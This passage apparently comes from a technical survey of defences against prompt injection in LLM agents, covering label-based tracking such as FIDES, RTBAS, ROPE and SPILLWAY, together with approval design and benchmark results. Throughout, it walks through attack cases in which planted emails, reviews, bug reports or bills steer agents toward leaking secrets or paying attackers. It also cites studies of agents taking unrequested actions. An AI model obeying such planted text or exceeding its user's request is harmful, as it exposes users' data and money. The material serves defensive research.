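Costa and colleagues proved that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Suppose an agent has carried out some sequence of tool calls. Let $g$ be the combined effect of those calls on stored data, and write $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ if two sets of stored data agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

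$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

In other words, if the same calls ran again with different secrets, everything an outsider can see would be the same, so no secret can have been copied into a public place, directly or through a chain of tools.

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what the choice of calls reveals. If the assistant opens a hotel's page only when the user's calendar is free, the site's owner can learn something about the calendar from the visit, even though the request contains no calendar data. The definition also leaves out the timing of calls and the size of network messages.

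A stronger property, *non-interference*, would also cover the choice of calls. It requires that nothing an outsider can observe depend on the secrets. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool with public effects after calling one that might have read a secret. For example, a travel assistant could not book anything after looking at the calendar. Explicit secrecy is a compromise that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy tracker for Android phones, had already adopted.

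The proof assumes that the tools work correctly and that the labels are right. It applies to any model, even one that is easily fooled, because the software runs the checks without using the model.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the fixed attack that worked best against that model. They reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and discarded those they considered wrong, such as attacks counted as successful even though the policy had blocked the call. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, because its planning model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

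The checks alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks. What FIDES adds by hiding data is that the agent can do more of its work while the checks are on. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked:

| Model and agent | Office suite | Travel agency | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
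| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

On Slack, the basic agent completed 93.3% of tasks without the checks and 20.0% with them, and FIDES recovered about a third of the loss. Averaged over the four workplaces, with the same checks on, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, an early reasoning model. The travel agency was an exception. Many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks did not lower the basic agent's completion rate. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables there.

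These 2025 figures come from models that are now far behind, but they suggest which losses a better model could reduce. About 44% of the bank tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data dependent, such as reading a bill and following its instructions. The policies are supposed to block most of these, which limits task completion to about 56% and 57%. FIDES with o1 was already close to both limits. It had much more room to improve in the office suite and the travel agency, where at least 90% of tasks are data independent.

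Hiding data from an agent can also make its decisions worse without breaking any rule. In one bank task, the user wanted the password changed if a suspicious transaction had come in. The transaction descriptions were stored in variables that the model never opened. It judged a transaction suspicious from the size of the payment and changed the password. The software allowed this because the amounts were trusted data.

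Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to the protected agents, because the undefended agent acts without asking anyone, while real products usually make the user approve consequential actions. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals, and how many approvals it needs across all the tasks it completes. An agent with labels needs to ask only about calls that fail a policy. On AgentDojo, adding labels alone cut the number of approvals by up to a third without lowering the completion rate.

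Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is told the labels and policies. Before it opens a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and which calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to vouch for data. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals across all tasks. On WASP, a second benchmark in which every task is data independent, it needed none. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant each one, so the figures measure convenience, not how well people would judge the remaining requests.

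### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. It can read reports, read and write files, and post public comments. An attacker files a report that tries to make the agent publish a file of passwords and keys. The framework handles it as follows:

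1. The report arrives with an untrusted, public label.
2. Suppose the model falls for the planted text and opens the file of secrets. The framework allows this, but the file is private, so the conversation is now both untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the contents as a comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.
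4. If the planted text had told the agent to change a file instead, the framework would have stopped that too, because the tool for writing files refuses to run in an untrusted conversation.

In this walkthrough, the main model reads the report directly. By default, the framework stores untrusted text in variables and passes questions about it to a quarantined model. The default requires an extra model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

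Microsoft has also added labels to the software that connects agents to GitHub, and experimental checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. These checks cover only some of the GitHub tools so far.

### Where labels come from

A policy check is only as reliable as the labels it uses, and the tests on AgentDojo provide little evidence of how well people assign those labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore covered every attack route in the benchmark, but designers of real agents can't label data this way because they don't know in advance which attacks they will face.

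For some data, the surrounding system already records where it came from and who can read it. Mail servers can authenticate an email's sender, and its recipients provide an initial list of readers, although someone may have forwarded it since. Other labels rest on rough assumptions. Microsoft's labeling for GitHub marks everything in a public repository as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted. If an employee copied a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the report would be labeled trusted.

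Forgetting a label can be worse than choosing a poor one, because Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the developer of the travel assistant forgot to label the tool that fetches reviews, the policies would still run but would allow calls that a review had triggered. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. For existing tools without labels, it suggests cautiously guessing that results are untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world and private if it requires a login.

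Tools can also remove a label by accident. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that lists sent messages and labels them public. The agent could send a private note to the user and read it back as public. The designer therefore has to check how tools affect one another's data as well as label each tool.

Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on detectors in this way can weaken the guarantees. Nasr and colleagues got past detectors easily, so a label upgraded this way would offer very little protection against a determined attacker.

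### Keeping labels from spreading too far

Any part of the context might influence a model's next output, so cautious software has to apply the most restrictive label to everything the model produces. Over a long task, more and more data gets labeled untrusted and secret, a problem known as *label creep*. In Agent Framework, once an untrusted report enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report.

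Before each step, RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System) uses a *screener* to pick out the parts of the context the model seems to need, and software joins their labels. The software then masks every part whose label is more restrictive than that join, and the model chooses its next call based on what is left. If the call violates the policy, the user has to confirm it. For instance, when the travel assistant emails Ana a note about the conference, the screener can leave out the reviews, so the model writes the email without seeing them and the email can be trusted.

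The screener reads untrusted text, so an injection could cause it to make mistakes, but the masking limits the damage. If the screener wrongly leaves out a planted review, the review never reaches the model. If it wrongly includes one, the label becomes untrusted and the policy applies in full. Mistakes can therefore lead to extra confirmations for the user or a failed task, but they shouldn't let an untrusted instruction pass as a trusted one.

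Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that judges which parts of the input matter, and the other is a small neural network that uses *attention scores*, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack that violated the policies succeeded with either screener. Without attacks, the agent's completion rate fell by 10% with the language model and by 7.4% with the neural network, although the network's training data came from 40 AgentDojo test cases. Slack was again the hardest workplace, with completion rates of 22% and 33%. The researchers skipped every call that needed confirmation, so an agent with a user available to confirm calls would have completed more tasks.

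One office-suite attack got past the tracking because the planted text was in a document labelled as the user's own. Zhong and colleagues present this as a limit of any system based on labels.

Another test used 37 shopping, banking and flight-booking tasks to check for accidental leaks of private data. An agent that asked for confirmation every time did so needlessly in 30% of cases. RTBAS with the language-model screener asked needlessly in 8%, but failed to ask when it should have in 11%. In those cases it usually masks the private data, so the task probably fails. Running a screener roughly doubled the tokens and time used per task.

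An earlier method by Siddiqui and others, which Costa and colleagues call more permissive propagation, looks for a subset of the context that would produce a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from that subset alone. The new answer is about as useful and can have a less restrictive label. Zhong and colleagues say that this takes 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six levels of labels, and that the method labels only the answer and cannot check tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, lists newer systems that also try to track influence more finely. It describes one of them, Agent-Sentry, as checking whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

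### Labels lost in summaries

Long tasks eventually fill the model's context. Many agents then have a model summarise the earlier conversation and continue from the summary, a step called *compaction*. Under the join rule, the summary has to inherit the most restrictive label of everything it covers. If the software drops the labels, a stranger's text can appear in the summary as if the user had written it.

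In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the agent software inserted the summary as a user message. This matters for any safeguard that reads the user's messages to decide what the agent may do. They tested one such safeguard, Progent, which turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. They didn't test FIDES, which works differently but also needs to know who wrote each piece of text.

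In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A planted transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. When the agent's context is later compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and now permits a single transfer, to the attacker. Over 100 pairings of tasks and attacks, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent, compared with 33 against an undefended agent. Progent normally writes its list of permitted tool calls once per session, which would avoid the problem, but the agent then completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new list for each request.

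Newer models that write the summaries flag planted instructions but rarely flag planted facts. In another test, the user had already given the landlord's account number, and an attacker's notice stated a different one as fact. When the user then asked the agent to pay the rent, permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

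Fei and colleagues proved that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the chance that a safeguard accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the safeguard has only the text to go on, then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they can always be told apart. If an attacker writes notices exactly as a real landlord would, the distance is 0, so the safeguard must accept fake and real notices equally often.

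The solution is to give the safeguard a separate input. Software authenticates each user message when it arrives and preserves it word for word for the safeguard, while the agent continues to work from the summary. If any message is missing or altered, the safeguard permits nothing. With this protection, no attack succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs, and eight adaptive attacks also failed.

Microsoft is considering whether to relax labels in Agent Framework after compaction, since the original untrusted text is no longer in the context. Fei and colleagues' results are a strong argument against doing this automatically. An attacker's account number can survive in the summary, and nobody can tell from the wording where it came from.

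### Rules that depend on the request

FIDES labels a source the same way whatever the user asks for. But if the user tells the assistant to send the itinerary to the address in the organiser's latest email, that email is a legitimate source for the address, though it wouldn't be for most other requests. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the rules vary with the request.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request, along with basic account details and a list of sensitive arguments such as payment recipients. For each argument, it decides where an acceptable value may come from. It doesn't read any tool results, so injected content can't influence these rules. A value can come from:

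- the user's request or the user's own account identity;
- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from the organiser's verified address;
- the user's own protected records, such as a list of past orders.

Web pages and ordinary files don't count as accepted sources, even if the user mentions them, unless the system can verify who wrote them. When the agent requests a consequential tool call, software allows it only if each guarded value has an exact match in the accepted sources.

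The planning model can read everything and change its plan freely, because ROPE doesn't track what influenced it. This avoids label creep but gives a narrower guarantee. Ma and colleagues proved that a value can't reach a guarded argument if it appears only in text an attacker could write. The proof assumes that the system identifies sources correctly, that outsiders can't write to the protected records, and that the list of sensitive arguments is complete. An injection can still lead the agent to choose the wrong accepted value. In the Lisbon task, a planted review couldn't redirect Ana's email to a stranger, but it might get the agent to send her an email the user never wanted.

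On AgentDyn, with no attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% undefended. DRIFT, the next best of the secure defences, completed 18.3%. ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. Adaptive attacks made little difference to ROPE, since rewording an injection doesn't change where its values come from.

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their main tests on AgentDyn and AgentDojo. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient it was allowed to contact, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user's request relied entirely on a source that an attacker could write to for a sensitive detail. ROPE also blocks legitimate tasks that rely on such a source. When a user asked the agent to download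 an electricity bill and pay it, ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

The results depend heavily on which model writes the rules. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. With cheaper models, attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%, because those models loosened rules that should have stayed strict. When the models could only tighten the default rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

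### Leaks that involve no injection

An outsider can also get private data by asking for it in a way the agent doesn't recognise as a request. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested agents that held someone's private records and dealt with other people on their behalf. In one attack, the outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about the person and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the outsider can tell which facts are true from the entries it leaves.

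Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of leak, since the agent reveals the facts through its choice of what to delete. Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, looks for such leaks directly. Software outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows the call if the private data's owner has approved the recipient, and blocks it if the recipient is on a list of untrusted recipients. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the private records with the proposed output and decides whether the output reveals anything.

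Across three benchmarks and eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences, all of which relied on prompts. In tests on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack's leak rate was 34.7% with an existing privacy checker and zero with FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. They write that it leaves enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues describe ordinary software that compares the labels before every call. FlowSeal, by contrast, uses a model to make the final decision when the recipient is unknown. That model is separate from the agent's conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate, and it can recognise a paraphrase or a revealing omission that labels would miss. But the proof that FlowSeal keeps private data in holds only as long as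 this model makes no mistakes.

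## Deciding what may cross back, and who approves it

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "If this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." Whether the assistant should create an event depends on text that a stranger may have written. A planning model that learns nothing about the email can't do the task, so some information has to cross back from the untrusted side. The designer has to decide how much, in what form, and whether a person should confirm the resulting action.

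### Tasks that depend on untrusted data

A complete barrier fails for the tasks that Costa and colleagues call data dependent. To define these formally, let $D$ be the set of states the stored data could be in. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences (tool calls followed by a final answer) that solve the task when the data is $d$. The task is *data independent* if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

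That is, at least one sequence works whatever the data contains.

"Send my latest three emails to a colleague on Slack" is data independent, because the agent can pass the emails along by variable name without reading them. "Summarise them and send the summary" is also data independent, though a quarantined model has to write the summary. Scheduling a meeting if an email asks for one is data dependent, because the email's content determines whether the agent should call the calendar tool.

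Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand:

| Type of task | Office suite | Travel agency | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent, no model needs to read the data | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data independent, with a quarantined model reading | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Only two of the 40 office tasks are data dependent, so the suite barely tests how well an agent handles requests like the meeting one.

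### Yes-or-no answers and fixed lists

FIDES can handle the meeting request by letting a very small answer across:

1. The agent fetches the email, and the software stores its text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether the email contains a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no.
3. The planning model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planning model doesn't open.
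5. The planning model requests the calendar event and passes the second variable to the tool.

The software enforces the format in step 2 with *constrained decoding*, which restricts a model's output to a given pattern. Even if an injection in the email completely takes over the quarantined model, the planning model still receives only a yes or a no.

An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is one bit for yes or no and about 4.3 bits for one hotel out of 20. The bits add up, so the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the same email can carry ten bits, enough to pick one of 1,024 possibilities. Designers should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the format of the answers. The same bound applies to leaks, since one yes-or-no answer about a private document reveals at most one bit of it.

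FIDES can record the format in the data's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. But the event details from step 4 are still free text. A planted email could put a false address or a link in the calendar, and any agent that reads the calendar later will encounter it. The event therefore has to keep its untrusted label.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents three agents built around this idea. Their quarantined models may return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and items from a list written in advance, plus variables that the planning model can't open. The agents also cap the length of any list of answers, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

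Their shopping agent never shows the planning model a review. A quarantined model reads each review separately and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planning model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The calendar agent receives a list of proposed time slots, and the bug-fixing agent receives a category of bug with file and line numbers. The results were:

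| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The narrow format barely reduced the success rate where a few numbers or time slots were all the agent needed. A bug report also explains what went wrong, and without that explanation the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Designing the format for bug reports also took considerable trial and error.

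The zeros mean that no injected command reached the planning model. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false value in the right format.

### The Paris hotel

An example from Costa and colleagues shows how much damage one wrong value can do. A user asks the agent to check the reviews of Le Marais Boutique, a hotel in Paris, and to book it from 11 to 15 January if its rating is above 4. The tool returns the rating and reviews together, and FIDES stores them in a variable. A quarantined model writes a summary for the user and separately answers whether the rating is above 4. The planning model reads only that answer, which is "true", and makes the reservation.

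The user chose the hotel and the dates, so an injection that controls this answer can't book somewhere else or send the itinerary to a stranger. But a planted review could make the quarantined model answer "true" for a hotel rated 3.1, and the user would then pay for four nights in a hotel the agent should have rejected. Returning fewer bits leaves an attacker fewer outcomes to choose from, but doesn't limit how harmful the worst one can be.

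Whether the software allows this booking depends on the policy. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues let the reservation tool run only in a trusted conversation. Opening the untrusted answer makes the conversation untrusted, so this policy would block the booking even if the hotel really had a rating of 4.8. They also describe a looser policy that lets a consequential action depend on an untrusted value if that value is only a yes or a no. They argue, rightly, that a single yes or no is unlikely to hijack the planning model, but the answer could still be wrong, and this policy would allow the booking anyway. They left constrained decoding out of their tests, so FIDES's published completion rates don't show how much the looser policy would help.

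In this case a designer can avoid the problem because the booking site calculates the rating. The tool can return it in a separate trusted field, and ordinary software can compare it with 4. Text in a review then can't change the comparison, although fake guests could still push up the average.

### Addresses and accounts that no list contains

A fixed list works only if someone can write down the options in advance. To reply to a new correspondent, for example, the agent needs an email address that isn't on any list. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses the field such a value arrived in to determine whether to accept it. Tools return an email's sender and body in separate fields, and injected instructions normally arrive in free text such as the body.

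Before the agent sends, shares or pays anything, SPILLWAY checks the recipient or account. It accepts a value that appears in the user's request. It also accepts one that a read-only tool returned in an identity field, such as a sender or a channel member, unless that value appears in free text too. It normally rejects an address that appears only in the body of a document.

That would also block some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to the address in the meeting notes. A few fixed rules allow values that the user referred to indirectly, and a language model acting as judge can approve some of the other refused calls. To keep attackers from exploiting the judge, a filter removes text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it, and the judge never considers a recipient or account found in the removed text. When the researchers ran the judge without the filter and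 the user asked to pay a bill, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with three small models. With the benchmark's standard attack, none of 2,847 attempts sent anything to an attacker's target. Under attack, the agents completed 47.4% of the user's tasks with SPILLWAY and 41.7% without it. When nobody attacked, they completed 52.2% with it and 54.0% without it. Attacks that other researchers had optimised against a different defence succeeded in 1.4% of 144 held-out bank cases. No attacker in these tests had adapted to SPILLWAY.

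The guarantee assumes that attackers can write only free text, but anyone who emails the user also fills in the sender field. Lim and colleagues tested attacks through that field in 126 cases. Only one attack succeeded against the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, so the test shows little about how well SPILLWAY handles such attacks.

A booking has no recipient to check, so SPILLWAY has separate rules for it. SPILLWAY refuses a booking the user never requested unless the judge restores it. If the user asked for the cheapest room, software can compare prices in the tool's structured listing and refuse any other room. If the user asked for the quietest hotel, the listing usually has no field for quietness, so the judge decides.

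### Approving an action or endorsing the data

In Microsoft's design, a policy can allow a tool call, block it or leave the decision to the user. The sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows the message if no untrusted text has influenced the conversation, or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the system asks the user for approval and lists the people who would gain access.

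The user can approve a single action or endorse the data behind it. *Endorsement* is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The agent would normally have to ask for approval ten times, but if the user endorses the email, it can complete all ten items without asking again.

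Endorsement saves effort, but more depends on a single decision. Prudentia treats endorsed text as trusted from then on, for any purpose. If the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the agent can carry that out too. Endorsement is therefore safest for short text that the user has read. Prudentia has no equivalent for private data, because whether someone should receive a secret depends on the message.

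### Measuring autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues define autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out securely without asking a person. They measure it in two ways. Let $v_i$ be the number of tool calls in task $i$ that the policy can't clear, each of which needs approval, and let $C$ be the set of tasks the agent completes out of $n$. Then

$$\text{approval load} = \sum_{i \in C} v_i, \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in C : v_i \le k\}|}{n}$$

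TCR@$k$ is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each. The load excludes failed tasks, in which agents often repeated a blocked call past the point where a real user would have stopped them.

On AgentDojo, they compared FIDES and Prudentia with an agent that has no labels and asks about every consequential call, and with one that only adds labels. With GPT-5, the newest model they tested, the results were:

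| Agent | Approval load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Prudentia needed roughly one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, compared with about three for every four without labels. That low rate depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did and had three times the approval load. Prudentia also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per bank task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 cents for the agent that only adds labels.

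The second benchmark, WASP, has an agent post comments and upvote posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where other posts contain text meant to hijack it. The agent without labels needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the site and model, because it had to ask before every click or keystroke that could matter. When it ran without approvals, attacks diverted it in 15–61% of cases. Prudentia needed no approvals, stopped every attack and completed at least as many tasks. WASP is the easiest setting for Prudentia because the agent never has to open a stranger's post.

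### How people respond to repeated requests

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show a problem, since most requests are presumably harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested what people do when some requests should be refused. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

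Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions, which the agent had come up with itself. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, nearly all with a participant's approval. Fewer requests alone therefore didn't make people more careful. No attacker was involved, however, and some participants may have wanted the extra actions.

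People who tire of approval requests may also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, which some do to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave them too little information. It might show a command to run a script, but not what the script would do to their files.

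Users also care about when they are asked to confirm an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming everything at the end. This is only a preference, and people may not catch more mistakes that way.

### What to show the person who approves

A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

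They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
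| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the pending action, which is taken from the software's records instead of the agent's description. It also shows the combined effect, with links to the steps that support it. For example, it might show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. If the details of the action change after the review, the software has to check them again.

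Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether reorganising it also helped. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real users might do worse, because attacks are much rarer in ordinary use and people have less reason to be alert.

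The screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from, and a violation the software misses never appears in the summary. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues had it block actions automatically instead of informing a person, harmful outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

An attacker may also try to influence the approval screen. Prudentia uses fixed policy checks to determine when to ask for approval, so an injection can't make the agent skip the request. But the request may display text that the attacker wrote. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a resistant screen to future work and suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't change.

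### An order for the choices

These methods work best in a particular order, because each later one relies more on someone's judgement or gives up more of the task:

1. Take the value from a trusted source, such as the user's request, an account record or a field that outsiders can't fill in. This is failing if strangers turn out to be able to write to the source, as with the sender field of an email.
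2. If no trusted source has the answer, let it cross as a yes or no, a number within a range or an item from a fixed list, provided that the user could live with the worst option. Warning signs are developers adding free-text fields to make tasks work, or an answer that flips when one review is removed.
3. If the worst option would be too costly, ask the user, and show what will happen and where the data came from. If users approve nearly everything within seconds or switch the requests off, their approval no longer offers much protection.
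4. Refuse if the user couldn't judge the request either, or if a mistake would be too serious. For example, SPILLWAY never gives a new person access to a workspace when only a tool result names that person, and its judge can't overrule this. Refusal is failing if users start pasting the untrusted text into their own requests to get the work done, because the agent will then treat it as trusted.

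## Keeping the recommendation itself from being steered

In one of the attacks in AgentDojo's travel agency, planted text gets the assistant to urge the user to visit a place the attacker chose. The attack succeeds if that praise appears in the answer. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not protect against it. This is a text-to-text attack that changes no tool calls and leaks no secrets, so their policies have nothing to block.

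FIDES's perfect record on AgentDojo therefore excludes attacks of this kind. With policy checks on, the benchmark's own scoring still counted 11 successful attacks on the basic agent in the travel agency. Costa and colleagues excluded all 11, for example because the policy allowed the action or because only the text of the answer had changed. The benchmark counted 14 successful attacks on a simpler agent that hid untrusted tool results from its model, probably because that agent copied stored text, including planted sentences, into its answers, where the user could still see it.

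CaMeL's developers also left text-to-text attacks out of scope, as Narisetty and colleagues note. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL checks what goes into a tool but not what the agent tells the user, so a summary could pass on an instruction hidden in a PDF and a person might follow it. It proposes auditing each answer before display. An audit might catch a request to forward a file, but injected praise for a hotel would be much harder to detect. *SecInfer* (2025) raises the more basic objection that products that summarise reviews or search results often call no tools, so a policy on tool calls doesn't help them.

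Costa and colleagues reply that the text is still labeled untrusted. Software can show the label to the user, block the text, or build answers only from trusted sources, though they warn that this last option could make the agent much less useful. In their Paris example, the agent booked the hotel and told the user, but its reply contained a variable name instead of the review summary. If the designer accepts untrusted text in answers, software can fill in the summary, and the user then reads whatever the quarantined model wrote.

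The designer has to limit how much any one piece of untrusted text can change the answer, because labels and blocks don't make the advice itself any better.

### Reading each review alone

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine this problem in a product recommender that finds products in an online store and summarises what buyers liked and disliked. In the simplest version, one model reads all the reviews together, so a single planted instruction can promote one product or discredit another. They propose the *map-reduce* pattern. In the map step, a separate model reads each document on its own and returns a restricted result. The reduce step combines the results. They want each review to affect only the product it was written about, and no single review to count for too much.

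Adapted to the Lisbon request, with ratings as the restricted result, the design works like this:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into fixed categories, such as quietness and cleanliness, before any model reads a review.
2. Software collects the reviews and records which hotel each one belongs to.
3. A quarantined model reads one review, with no other reviews in its context, and returns a rating from 1 to 5 for each category, or "not mentioned".
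4. Software rejects any answer in another format and averages the ratings for each hotel.
5. Software ranks the hotels, and the agent presents the best few.

An injection can take over the quarantined model in step 3, but the most it can do is make the model return a 5 or a 1 for the reviewed hotel. The attacker could have achieved the same result without a hidden command by writing a fake glowing or damning review.

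Software assigns each review to a hotel, so a review of one hotel can't lower the rating of another. An attacker who wanted to discredit competitors with made-up safety problems, as in Zendel and colleagues' tests, would have to post on each competitor's page.

The explanation at the end can undo this protection. If a model rereads the raw reviews to explain why a hotel came first, planted text can steer the explanation. For summaries of job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the planning model write a template sentence with blanks and a small program that computes the values to fill them. For hotels, the sentence might state which hotel scored highest for quietness, by how much and from how many reviews. Outsiders could still falsify the values but not choose the wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that getting good templates from the model may take the user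 considerable effort.

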